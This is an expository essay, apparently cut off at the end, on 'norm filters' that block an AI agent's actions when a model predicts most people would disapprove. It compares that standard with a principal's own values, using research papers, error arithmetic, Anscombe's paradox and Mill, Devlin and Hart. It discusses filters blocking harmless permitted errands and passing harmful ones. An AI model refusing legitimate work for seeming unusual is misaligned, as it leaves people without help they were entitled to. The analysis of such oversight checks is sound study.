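# Predicting what most people would accept versus serving a particular principal's values

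## The two standards and the two ways a filter can err

An AI agent is a program, now usually run on a large language model, that takes actions for somebody, such as buying things, sending messages or moving money. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. Agents sometimes propose bad actions, so researchers have looked for automatic checks on them. One candidate is a second model that predicts how people in general would judge a proposed action and blocks it if most would find it unacceptable.

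That check applies the majority's standard. The principal's standard is what that particular person or organization wants and cares about. The two agree on most errands. For example, most principals and most members of the public would object to theft and accept a grocery order. When the standards differ, the check can stop an odd action that the principal was entitled to take (a false block) or approve an ordinary-looking one that does harm or that the principal would have refused (a false pass).

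*Claude's Constitution*, the AI company Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. Serving a principal does not mean doing whatever the principal asks, because other people's interests still count. For example, when Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate toward the other party, who is not a principal.

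### From a proposed action to a verdict

The agent first describes its next action in a sentence. A norm model, which is trained or prompted to predict how people judge actions socially, scores the sentence. A rule then turns the score into a decision. The norm model and the rule together make up a norm filter.

The plainest example comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, who put agents into 25 text adventure games, where the player moves by typing commands. For each candidate move the filter built a sentence out of the word "I", the action and a full stop. A language model that the researchers had trained on short moral scenarios scored the sentence for immorality, and the filter adjusted the agent's choice like this:

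Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ if f(a) > τ, and Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) otherwise.

Here Q(c, a) is the agent's estimate of how much reward action *a* will bring in situation *c*, f(a) is the immorality score, τ is the threshold and γ is a penalty. The researchers set γ to 10, which was large enough to effectively ban any action scoring above the threshold. They also tried subtracting the raw score, scaled by γ, with no threshold. The agent then made less progress in the games (3.08 percent of the remaining points, against 3.64 with the threshold), because the norm model was imperfect and, without a threshold to discard the score's finer detail, its small errors affected every choice.

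A softer design re-ranks the agent's possible actions. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used a classifier that gives each sentence two scores, one for "normative" and one for "non-normative". Non-normative behavior departs from expected social norms, whether or not it hurts anyone. The filter multiplied the agent's preference for each action by the difference between the two scores, and the agent then drew its action from the altered list.

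Neither design sends cases to a person. An agent with a real client can do so if its designer sets two thresholds. The filter then approves actions whose predicted approval is above the upper threshold, blocks those below the lower one, and passes those in the middle band to the principal or a supervisor. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, though without using a score. The middle band catches actions on which opinion is split or the norm model's prediction is uncertain. It will not catch an action that nearly everyone approves of but that is wrong for this client, because such an action scores near the top.

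The first step, putting the action into words, can change how the filter labels it. Al Nahian and colleagues hired 50 crowd workers to turn bare game commands into full sentences and kept three versions of each. In a game about a superhero and a bank robbery, two of the three sets of sentences produced an agent that strongly preferred the normative route. The third set produced a mixture because the classifier gave some of its sentences the opposite label. Averaged over the paraphrases, "make fun of others" scored as more normative than non-normative (0.32 against 0.20), while "go north" scored as more non-normative (0.27 against 0.31). That was a small classifier from 2019, and a current model is very unlikely to label "go north" as non-normative, but a person or a program still has to choose the sentence that the filter classifies.

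Both designs score an action from its description, and the input doesn't identify the principal. Two clients with opposite needs therefore get the same verdict on the same description.

### What "acceptable" can mean

An action has majority acceptability if more than half of a stated population would judge it acceptable. In symbols, let vᵢ(a) be 1 if person *i* in a population of *n* people would accept action *a*, and 0 if not. The action has majority acceptability when

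(1/n) Σ vᵢ(a) > 1/2.

We have to state the population because norms vary between places and most of the data come from the United States. The greater difficulty is vᵢ, because a person asked "is this acceptable?" may be answering any of several questions.

The social psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished descriptive norms, which are what most others do, from injunctive norms, which are what most others approve or disapprove of. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) has an example of each. An observer could check "People never eat on the bus" by riding buses, but could not check "You should not eat on the bus" that way. The two kinds of norm often conflict. In the example from *The Role of Network Structure and Initial Group Norm Distributions* (2019), everybody should recycle, yet many people don't. When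 the two conflict, behavior tends to follow the descriptive norm. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) cites a well-known field experiment in which people littered more in a littered place than in a clean one.

Toleration is a third attitude, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) defines as conditional acceptance of, or non-interference with, what one considers wrong but still tolerable. A person who tolerates a practice objects to it but has stronger reasons to let it be. Without the objection, the attitude would be indifference or approval.

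Suppose someone has an agent write and send his condolence notes. Few people do this, and many would probably say that one shouldn't, but most of them would tolerate it if they learned that a colleague had done it. A filter based on what people do, or on what they say one should do, would block the notes, while one based on what they tolerate would let them through. Toleration seems closest to what a filter has to decide, since the filter is applied to someone else's conduct, but none of the datasets described below includes questions about it.

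Some work mixes injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of, with descriptive norms, which concern what people usually do. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained the classifier behind the superhero experiment on a children's comic strip about proper and improper behavior, which is a source of injunctive norms. For two further test sets, they asked crowd workers to consider whether the behavior would be surprising in its context. That is closer to a descriptive question, because a lie from a habitual liar is improper but unsurprising.

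For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had annotators (people who label examples used to train or test a model) record separately whether an action was good or bad, how much cultural pressure people feel about it, whether it was legal, and what share of people would probably agree with the judgment. Annotators judged some actions clearly good or bad but left them to people's discretion, and judged others morally neutral but reported strong pressure for or against them. A filter trained on the pressure labels would therefore block different things from one trained on the good-or-bad labels in the same dataset.

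### Where a norm model gets its standard

To predict what most people would accept, researchers usually have several annotators judge each of many short descriptions of behavior, merge the votes into a single majority label, and train a model to predict that label from the text. The best-known example is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations.

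This method removes detail at each stage. Forbes and colleagues collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit, an advice column and a corpus of short stories, and had crowd workers write 292,000 rules of thumb about them. They asked the workers to explain social norms as they would to a five-year-old, and to avoid being too specific. For example, workers could write a rule against selfishness but not one about sharing a particular dish with a younger brother. That makes sense if the aim is to catalog general norms, but it also removes the details on which one principal differs from another.

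Merging the votes removes more, because with five annotators a 3–2 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same majority label. Some researchers keep soft labels (the share of annotators who chose each label) or train annotator-level models, which predict how a particular annotator or kind of annotator would judge, but a single label is simpler. Frazier and colleagues went further and dropped contested items from their two crowdsourced test sets. For plot summaries from a 1920s handbook for writers, they discarded any item on which more than one of five annotators dissented, which removed 38 percent of the set and left 555 of 900 items. For science fiction plots, they discarded any item with a single dissent, which removed 44 percent and left 445 of 800. The accuracy figures for those sets therefore describe easy cases and leave out the items on which a principal was most likely to differ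 from the crowd.

Their training labels came from a comic strip rather than a vote. The strip has two characters, Gallant, who always behaves properly, and Goofus, who never does, and the label of each of its 1,387 sentences depended on which character was acting. When 20 people labeled sentences from the strip, they matched these labels 82 percent of the time, while the best trained model matched them 91 percent of the time. A norm model learns whatever standard its labels contain, which in this case was the standard of an American children's magazine.

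A designer can skip the labeling step by asking a large language model what most people would accept. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviors with 15 settings, producing scenarios such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. About 40 Americans rated each of the 555 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then told several models to imagine such a group of raters and estimate the average rating. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the true averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. The comparison slightly favored the model, since the participants gave their own ratings while the model had to predict the mean.

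An average also differs from a majority. If four people out of ten rate an action 9 and six rate it 3, the mean is 5.4, above the middle of the scale, although most of the group thinks the action inappropriate. A designer who wants majority acceptability has to ask for the share of people who approve. Other prompts elicit neither measure. One in *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) tells the model to act as "a typical reasonable adult" with extensive knowledge of ordinary contemporary norms and judge whether a situation is socially acceptable. The answer is one imagined person's verdict and doesn't show how many others would agree.

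### Why designers turn to the majority

A system might serve a principal indirectly, by predicting what most people would accept, because the principal's own values are rarely available. Human values are complex and "often unspoken", as Hendrycks and colleagues put it. Anthropic uses the term "background desiderata" for standards that a user expects a response to meet but might not mention even if asked to spell out the goal. For example, someone who wants a bug fixed probably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language, but would never think to say so.

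Writing the principal's values down as rules works poorly, because an open world contains endless undesirable outcomes and an agent can defeat a rule's purpose without breaking it. Learning the values by watching the principal is slow and takes a lot of resources. Frazier and colleagues add that an agent that learns on the job may do harm before it has learned enough, and that people find it hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. A general norm model avoids these problems. Its makers train it once on other people's judgments, and it then works for a new client from the first day without any data about that client, which lets the task designer concentrate on the task.

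This is a good argument for a starting point but a weaker one for a final verdict. Frazier and colleagues called their model a "prior", which in statistics is an initial belief that later evidence can revise, and they meant it to complement learning from demonstrations. A filter with a hard threshold can't be revised this way, so an action that fails the threshold stays blocked however much the agent has learned about its client.

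### The four cases

Whether most people would approve of a proposed action is a separate question from whether the action is legitimate and wanted. "Legitimate" here means lawful, within the principal's own purview, and free of serious wrong to others. The table assumes that the norm model predicts the majority's view correctly.

| | Legitimate, and the principal wants it | Harmful, or the principal would reject it |
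|---|---|---|
| **Most people approve** | Correct pass: the agent reorders a household's usual groceries. | False pass: the agent locks a client's savings into an ordinary five-year deposit, six weeks before she must pay for a house. |
| **Most people disapprove** | False block: a performance artist's agent tries to order sixty kilograms of fish heads for a gallery floor. | Correct block: the agent tries to forge a relative's signature on a loan. |

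The artist's order is non-normative and harmless. Frazier and colleagues note in their definitions that non-normative behavior need not be "devoid of value", but later in the paper they write of a "non-normative, and thus potentially harmful" policy. Blocking something for being strange, as a norm filter does, relies on the same inference. This affects businesses as well as artists. In an example from Anthropic, an airline tells its customer service model never to discuss current weather, even if a customer asks. Out of context, that looks like withholding useful information. A new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be giving authoritative advice about delays, and would comply.

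The deposit goes wrong for a different reason. Most people would approve of "I put the client's savings into a five-year fixed deposit", which describes a respectable act. But the client's calendar shows that she needs the money before the deposit matures, and she loses the house because she can't withdraw it. The filter could not have detected this from the action alone, however it was worded.

The right-hand column contains two kinds of false pass. In the first, the principal wants an action that harms someone, such as a conventional business practice that cheats customers who don't read the small print. In the second, the action harms nobody, but the principal would refuse it. A minor example is an agent booking a good steakhouse for a vegetarian's birthday.

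The two errors also differ in how soon the person affected notices them. The artist finds out the same day that her order did not go through, and she can complain or buy the fish herself. The client with the deposit sees a normal, approved transaction and may learn of the problem only when the payment falls due. If the filter were scored against majority labels, both decisions would count as correct.

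## What a perfect predictor of majority opinion still gets wrong

Language models already predict average social judgments well, and they will probably get better at it. Better predictions reduce a norm filter's mistakes but can't eliminate them, because some come from using the majority's standard at all.

### Two sources of error

For each action an agent proposes for one principal, the right verdict is to pass it if it is legitimate and the principal wants it, and to block it otherwise. Let d be the share of these actions on which the majority's verdict differs from the right one, and let e be the share on which the norm model mispredicts the majority's verdict.

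The filter goes wrong if the model predicts the majority correctly and the majority is wrong for this principal. It also goes wrong if the majority is right and the model mispredicts it. If both mistakes happen on the same action they cancel, because there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose the two kinds of error are independent, so that the model is equally likely to misread the majority whether or not the majority is right for this principal. Then

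total error = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = d + e(1 − 2d).

As e falls to zero, the total falls to d.

As an invented example, suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions. Most people would approve of 880 that are right to take and 30 that are wrong, and disapprove of 40 that are right and 50 that are wrong. The majority's verdict is therefore wrong for this principal on 70 actions (30 + 40), so d is 0.07. The counts below are rounded.

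| Norm model's error rate (e) | False blocks | False passes | Total errors | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 124 | 32 | 156 | 172 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 30 | 79 | 98 |
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| No filter | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Cutting the prediction error rate e from 0.10 to 0.01 removes about 77 errors. Cutting it to zero removes about 9 more, and better prediction can't remove the rest. With perfect prediction, the filter still blocks 90 actions, and 40 of those blocks (44 percent) are mistakes.

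An agent with no filter makes 80 errors, only 10 more than with a perfect one. That comparison understates the filter's value a bit, because it counts false passes and false blocks equally when they can do very different amounts of damage. The perfect filter stops 50 bad actions but also blocks 40 good ones, which is worth it if a typical false pass does more than 0.8 times the damage of a typical false block. At e = 0.10, the filter stops 48 bad actions and blocks 124 good ones, so a false pass would have to be more than about 2.6 times as damaging.

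### Errors that overlap

The independence assumption is probably false. A principal is more likely to differ from the majority on actions that divide people, and models tend to do worse on those actions. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), one classifier of hateful and offensive posts had an accuracy of 0.826 on posts where the annotators agreed and 0.545 where they disagreed.

If the majority's mistakes and the model's mistakes are not independent, the total error is d + e − 2j, where j is the share of actions on which the majority is wrong and the model also mispredicts it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 actions are contested, and these include 50 of the 70 on which the majority is wrong. Suppose also that the model mispredicts the majority on 30 percent of contested actions and 5 percent of the others, or 10 percent overall. If the mistakes are independent within each group,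 the filter makes 138 errors, compared with 156 under full independence, because more of the mistakes cancel. The simple formula therefore probably overstates the errors of a mediocre norm model. A perfect model (e = 0) has no mistakes to cancel, so the total error is still d.

Only overlap can bring a filter below d. If the model mispredicts the majority on ten actions, and all ten are among the 70 where the majority is wrong, the total falls to 60. This filter beats a perfect predictor because it departs from the majority on actions the majority gets wrong. It might do that by luck, but doing it reliably would require information about the principal, or about harms that most people overlook.

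### A principal picked at random

We can calculate the average of d if we take the principal's own approval as the right answer. Suppose a share q of a population approves of an action, and the filter works for a randomly chosen member about whom it has no information. The filter disagrees with the principal with probability 1 − q if it passes the action and q if it blocks it. The lowest possible error rate for that action is the smaller of the two, min(q, 1 − q), and averaging this over all the actions gives the lowest possible error rate overall. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use the same formula for the lowest error that any classifier can reach when there are two possible labels.

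Suppose q is 0.95 for half the actions and 0.60 for the other half. A filter that follows the majority passes every action. It disagrees with the principal on 5 percent of the first half and 40 percent of the second, or 22.5 percent overall, so agreement can't exceed 77.5 percent.

Knowing the exact percentages doesn't raise this limit. If the filter passed the divisive actions only 60 percent of the time, to match the spread of opinion, it would disagree with the principal on 48 percent of them instead of 40. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about online moderation, where a site has to either remove a comment or leave it up. The paper tests a hypothetical classifier that always returns the majority's label for whether a comment is toxic. This classifier is perfect by the usual measure, but compared with the opinions of individual annotators,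 it has a ROC AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Predictions of everyday ethical judgments have a similar ceiling. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,000 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong and other users vote. It also estimated the score of an oracle that knows what share of the community would choose each of the five possible answers, but not how the particular voters answered. The oracle would reach an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken labels, of about 0.71 out of 1. It would reach about 0.85 on the simpler question of which of two briefly described actions is less ethical.

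Referring divided cases to the principal reduces errors because the principal's answer supplies the missing information. If the filter refers every action with q = 0.60, it errs only on the other half, and those errors come to 2.5 percent of all actions. But the principal then has to answer questions about half of the agent's actions. Background information about the principal can also reduce errors. Suppose that 90 percent of freelancers and 30 percent of employees approve of an action, and that the population is half of each. Overall approval is 60 percent, so a filter without information about the principal's job is wrong at least 40 percent of the time. With that information, the filter passes the action for freelancers and blocks it for employees, which lowers the error rate to 20 percent.

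The votes also have to come from the principal's own population. If 60 percent of the annotators approve of an action but only 40 percent of people in the principal's country do, a filter that follows the annotators' majority will give the wrong answer for 60 percent of its principals there.

Small annotator panels make the limit look higher than it is. When 40 percent of a population dissents, the minority in a panel of five averages only 30 percent of the votes, because many panels split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance. For the mix of actions above, panels of five would suggest a limit of about 83 percent instead of 77.5 percent. Ishida and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is generally biased and that the bias disappears as the number of annotators grows.

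### People who usually disagree with the majority

The 77.5 percent is an average over principals, and the filter can do far worse for some of them. Suppose the 5 percent who dissent on the widely accepted actions are always the same people and also belong to a fixed 40 percent who dissent on all the divisive ones. The filter then matches the views of 60 percent of principals on every action, 35 percent on half the actions, and 5 percent on none, which still averages 77.5 percent.

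For that last 5 percent, d is 1 and the formula d + e(1 − 2d) becomes 1 − e, so every improvement in the norm model makes the filter worse for them. For the 35 percent, d is 0.5 and the filter is wrong half the time however good the model is. This example is extreme, but a better predictor of the majority serves any principal worse if their d is above one half.

Dissent doesn't seem to fall on people at random. If it did, everyone would disagree with the majority at about the same rate over enough actions. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that annotators can disagree systematically, often because of their own values. According to *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), when a statement may offend a group, members of that group often disagree with most of the people who rate it. So the majority's verdict may fail the people with the most at stake.

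### Anscombe's paradox

Most people can be in this position, even though most people agree with the majority on each question. *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976), by the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, shows that a group can settle every question by majority vote and still leave most of its members on the losing side of most questions.

*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three questions. The voters could be five colleagues deciding what a shared agent may do without asking.

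| | Accept meetings | Reply to clients | Pay invoices | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Chloe | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| David | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Emma | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | |

Each permission passes by three votes to two, yet Ana, Ben and Chloe each lose on two of the three. If the colleagues cared equally about the three questions and voted on the permissions as a package, a majority would rather allow the agent none of them than all three. A norm filter also decides one action at a time, so a majority can support each of its verdicts while most of its principals would prefer a filter that reversed them all.

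This can't happen when people mostly agree. Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that there is no paradox if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the votes. This is because if more than half the people lose more than half the time, more than a quarter of all votes are losing votes. The colleagues' majorities average only 60 percent. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports a result by Laffond and Lainé that there is also no paradox if every two voters differ on less than about 41 percent of the questions, but Ana and Ben differ on two questions out of three.

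The mix of actions with an average majority of 77.5 percent barely passes Wagner's test. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) describes a more general version of the rule, under which a share α of the people can lose most of their votes only if the average majority is below 1 − α/2. At 77.5 percent, 44 percent of principals could still disagree with the filter on most actions.

The full paradox is rare in theory. Mbih and Valeu (2016), in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité*, calculated its frequency assuming that every way of dividing the voters among the possible sets of answers is equally likely. With three questions, the frequency approaches 3.125 percent as the number of voters grows. In their simulations with 99 voters, the paradox occurred about 1.8 percent of the time with five questions and 0.16 percent with eleven. An agent makes far more than eleven decisions, so by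 this model the paradox would almost never occur. But the model doesn't account for the clustering of real opinions, so these numbers are a weak guide to practice. It is more realistic to worry that a large minority will be outvoted on most questions than that a majority will be.

### When the right answer is uncertain

All of this arithmetic depends on every action having one right verdict for the principal, but people sometimes answer the same question differently. Gordon and colleagues estimated how often annotators depart from their usual answers, using cases where the same annotator had answered the same question twice. If someone departs from her usual answer with probability p each time, her two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so an annotator who contradicts herself 18 percent of the time gives an unusual answer 10 percent of the time. For the toxic comments, their estimate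 of p averaged about 12 percent.

This instability makes people look more divided than they are. With p at 10 percent, an action that 95 percent of people would usually approve of gets 86 percent of the votes, and one at 60 percent gets 58. Averaged over the two actions, the ceiling calculated from the raw votes would be 72 percent, when the real one is 77.5. Part of the apparent gap between a filter and its principals therefore comes from people's inconsistency, which no filter could match.

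For factual questions, such as whether a cleaning product will damage marble, the majority may be a better guide than the principal. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, and a larger group would do better still. The theorem doesn't apply to whether the principal wants her floor polished, because the other 100 people would not all be judging the same fact. Polling more people would improve the estimate of majority opinion and so reduce e, but it would not change d.

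The principal can also want something wrong. The min(q, 1 − q) limit counts agreement with the principal as success even if the action cheats somebody, but d as defined above counts that action as an error. Suppose 12 of the 30 false passes in the first example were ordinary sales practices that misled customers, and the principal was happy with them. Someone who thinks the agent should simply do what its principal wants would count those 12 as correct and put d at 0.058 instead of 0.07.

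## Arguments over whose standard an agent should answer to

Counting a norm filter's errors requires a view of which verdicts are right. In the counts above, the filter was right to pass an action if it was legitimate and the principal wanted it. People have long disagreed about that standard. Someone who thinks a community may enforce its morals would call some of the false blocks correct, and someone who thinks an agent owes its client plain obedience would call some of the false passes correct.

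### The operator's goals and everyone else's

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of AI alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whoever creates and controls it, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Someone who sets up an agent to run her own errands is both its operator and its principal.

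In one example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and the model increases political polarization. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed.

The case for settling for direct alignment is partly that a principal benefits from any extra time or knowledge her agent has only if it can use its own judgment to pursue her goals. Laws and customs also already bind her, so they limit what she may do through an agent. For example, a civilian may not program a robot to kill someone. If the principal obeys these norms and the agent does what she wants, other people have the same protection as before. Korinek and Balwit call this "social alignment by extension".

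An agent's principal may be unscrupulous, or the agent may misunderstand a decent one. Existing norms may also be out of date. When surveillance took a lot of labor, governments watched only a few important suspects, so a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. Now that AI has made surveillance less labor-intensive, the old norms leave a gap. Korinek and Balwit therefore want society to impose some norms directly on AI systems, as well as on the people who run them. This can also make violations easier to find, since testing a lending algorithm for bias is easier than testing many individual loan officers.

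Approval doesn't measure the externalities that separate social from direct alignment, so this argument doesn't clearly support a norm filter, even though a filter is one way to impose norms directly on an agent. Externalities are effects on other people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. Suppose an action would gain 950 people £1 each and cost another 50 people £100 each. If everyone votes in their own interest, 95 percent approve, although the group as a whole loses £4,050.

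Annotators are usually further from the effects than those voters, because they are judging a sentence about strangers. Most would accept "I cancel the catering order within the notice period", but they can't tell from it whether the caterer has already bought the food. Conversely, many people disapprove of the performance artist's fish heads, though nobody is worse off. Majority acceptability is therefore a poor stand-in for social alignment, and it was never meant to measure what one operator wants.

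Social alignment faces a particular difficulty because society may have no consistent preferences to align with. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Arrow generalized the problem in 1950, proving that under some modest conditions, no method of combining individual rankings always gives a consistent social ranking unless one person dictates the result.

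Korinek and Balwit reply that social alignment needs only the comparisons on which all or nearly all people agree, such as that saving lives is good, rather than a complete ranking. On other questions, people may agree to leave the choice to individuals, as they do when they let a company design its own products. A company that wins customers from a rival imposes a large cost on it, and society accepts this as long as the competition is lawful and benefits consumers. Where people disagree even about who should be free to choose, political institutions have to settle the matter.

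A majority filter classifies every action, however large the population, and treats 51 percent disapproval the same as 99 percent. Korinek and Balwit, by contrast, expect larger groups to agree on fewer things, so the list of settled comparisons should shrink as the population grows. A filter that blocked only what nearly everyone condemns would be closer to their proposal, but it would still measure opinions rather than effects.

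They also warn that a well-meaning operator who tries to serve society's preferences becomes a dictator if he misjudges those preferences or doesn't notice when they change. A company that trains a norm model once and uses it for years runs this risk.

Some writers put the affected people on the same footing as the client. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) counts them among an AI system's possible principals, along with its users and developers. By this definition, a transparent system that does its job almost perfectly is still misaligned if it serves one group of principals at another's expense. But "principal" then no longer means the person who gave the instruction, and we still have to decide how much weight each group should get.

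### Whether disapproval is a reason to interfere

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over a version of this question: whether society may stop someone from doing something just because most people think it is wrong.

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may use force or social pressure against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill thought that each person cares more about his own life, and knows far more about it, than anyone else does. Anyone who overrules him has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, are easy to misapply to a particular person. Mill also thought that people find out how to live well by trying different ways of living, so everyone loses if society suppresses the unusual ones.

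John Stuart Mill warned of bad laws and also of "the tyranny of the prevailing opinion and feeling", which he thought could reach further into the details of life than the law and leave fewer means of escape. He expected the public to be right more often than not about people's duties to others, because there it is judging its own interests, but quite as likely to be wrong as right about conduct that concerns only the person himself. He also did not count offense as harm. He wrote that a man's feeling for his own opinion and another man's annoyance at it are no more equal than the owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it.

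Mill allowed one kind of interference for a person's own sake. If someone starts across a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back. This doesn't infringe his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a possibility and he understands it, the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

Mill himself raised the objection that hardly anything a person does affects only himself. If he ruins his health or wastes his money, he may hurt his family and set a bad example. Mill answered that such conduct becomes society's business when it breaks a definite obligation to particular people. For example, nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but a policeman may be punished for being drunk on duty. If the conduct breaks no such obligation and doesn't perceptibly hurt anyone else in particular, Mill thought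 society could bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

In a 1959 lecture, reprinted in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965), the English judge Patrick Devlin disputed a government committee's view that private morality is not the law's business. The committee had recommended on that ground that private homosexual acts between consenting men should no longer be a crime. Devlin argued that shared moral ideas help hold a society together, and that a society may use the law to protect whatever it needs in order to exist, as it does when it punishes treason. He concluded that no area of private conduct is in principle beyond the law's reach.

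Even so, Devlin required real reprobation, not just a majority's dislike, and he wanted as much individual freedom as the integrity of society would allow. His test was whether any twelve people picked at random could be expected to condemn the practice unanimously after discussing it. If 60 percent of people condemn something, the chance that twelve random people all condemn it before discussion is about 0.2 percent. If 95 percent condemn it, the chance is about 54 percent. Discussion would change some minds, but Devlin's test is still much stricter than a bare majority.

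The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). If Devlin meant that private immorality causes societies to collapse, Hart said, he was making a historical claim without offering evidence. If he meant that a society simply *is* its shared morality, then every change in moral opinion would end one society and start another. Hart distinguished positive morality, which is what a group actually accepts, from critical morality, the principles we can use to judge what it accepts. A survey can establish only a group's positive morality. Hart also argued that no one who values liberty can recognize a right to be protected from the distress of merely knowing that others are doing what one thinks wrong, since punishing people for causing this distress would amount to punishing them because others object.

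Devlin answered that he had claimed only that immorality, like subversion, can threaten society, not that every deviation does. For that reason, he argued, the law cannot exempt immorality in advance. This position is more defensible, but it gives little support to a majority standard. If only some deviations are dangerous, someone has to show that a particular one is, and counting the people who disapprove doesn't show that.

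Hart agreed with Mill only in part. He thought Mill had overestimated how well people judge their own interests, and he accepted some laws that protect people from themselves, such as restrictions on the sale of drugs.

These writers were arguing about punishment and social pressure. A filter that blocks an errand is milder, since the client can usually do the errand herself, and Mill thought people were free to argue with or avoid someone whose conduct they disliked. One company's overly strict filter is therefore more a nuisance than a tyranny. If most agents used the same filter and people depended on them for banking and correspondence, it would be much closer to what Mill feared.

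### What a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject both one person's preferences and everybody's combined preferences as the target for an AI system. A person's preferences change as she learns, adapts to what is available or takes up a new way of life. They can conflict from one context to another, and she may have no preference between some options. A system that tries to satisfy her current preferences may also change them in undesirable ways, and sometimes what she wants is unacceptable.

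Combining many people's preferences adds another problem, because people's answers to one question can easily be taken as evidence about another. Most users may say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but this doesn't settle whether a company should build one. If most annotators don't notice that an image is demeaning or that a phrase is an antisemitic trope, a system that learns from their labels will let such content through.

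Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system serving one person should meet the criteria that fit its role. For a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality, a learned score of the client's preferences may be good enough. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows for certain what the client prefers, or that what she prefers in one context holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It recognizes that her values can take priority over a momentary request. It also respects other people, so it might dissuade an angry client from doing something cruel, and might refuse to harm someone directly. They suggest that this last limit could be seen as a version of Mill's harm principle.

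Under a role-based standard, annotators should answer "Is this what a good assistant would do for this client?" rather than "Is this acceptable?", the question used for a norm filter. Most people would find the fish-head order odd, but they might well agree that a performance artist's assistant should place it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already collect judgments of this kind. When annotators compare two answers from a language model, they usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would like for themselves.

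But someone has to decide what the role requires. If annotators decide by vote, the agent is again held to the majority's standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose contractualism, the view that moral rules get their authority from fair agreement. They argue that the people with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards, and that each standard should be one that nobody affected could reasonably reject. This can protect a minority in ways that a vote can't. Copyright holders, for example, might get a veto over a model that copies their stories, however many users would enjoy it. Developers can also give more weight to the people a decision is most likely to hurt.

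If the parties never agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms that people *would* agree to if they negotiated. They add that disagreement matters less when a system hardly affects anyone else, because each party can then run an agent on its own goals. This second reply is persuasive, and it fully covers the artist. The first is weaker, because somebody has to predict what people would agree to, probably with another language model. That model would be predicting something more relevant than approval, but its predictions would be harder to check, since researchers can poll people on what they approve of but can't observe a negotiation that never happened.

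### Duties of loyalty and care

Fiduciaries, such as lawyers, doctors and trustees, exercise judgment over someone else's interests and owe that person loyalty. Several writers have proposed similar duties for AI agents or the companies that make them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A principal can't foresee every situation in her instructions, and she can't watch everything the agent does without losing the benefit of delegating, so the law protects her by requiring the agent to use its discretion for her benefit.

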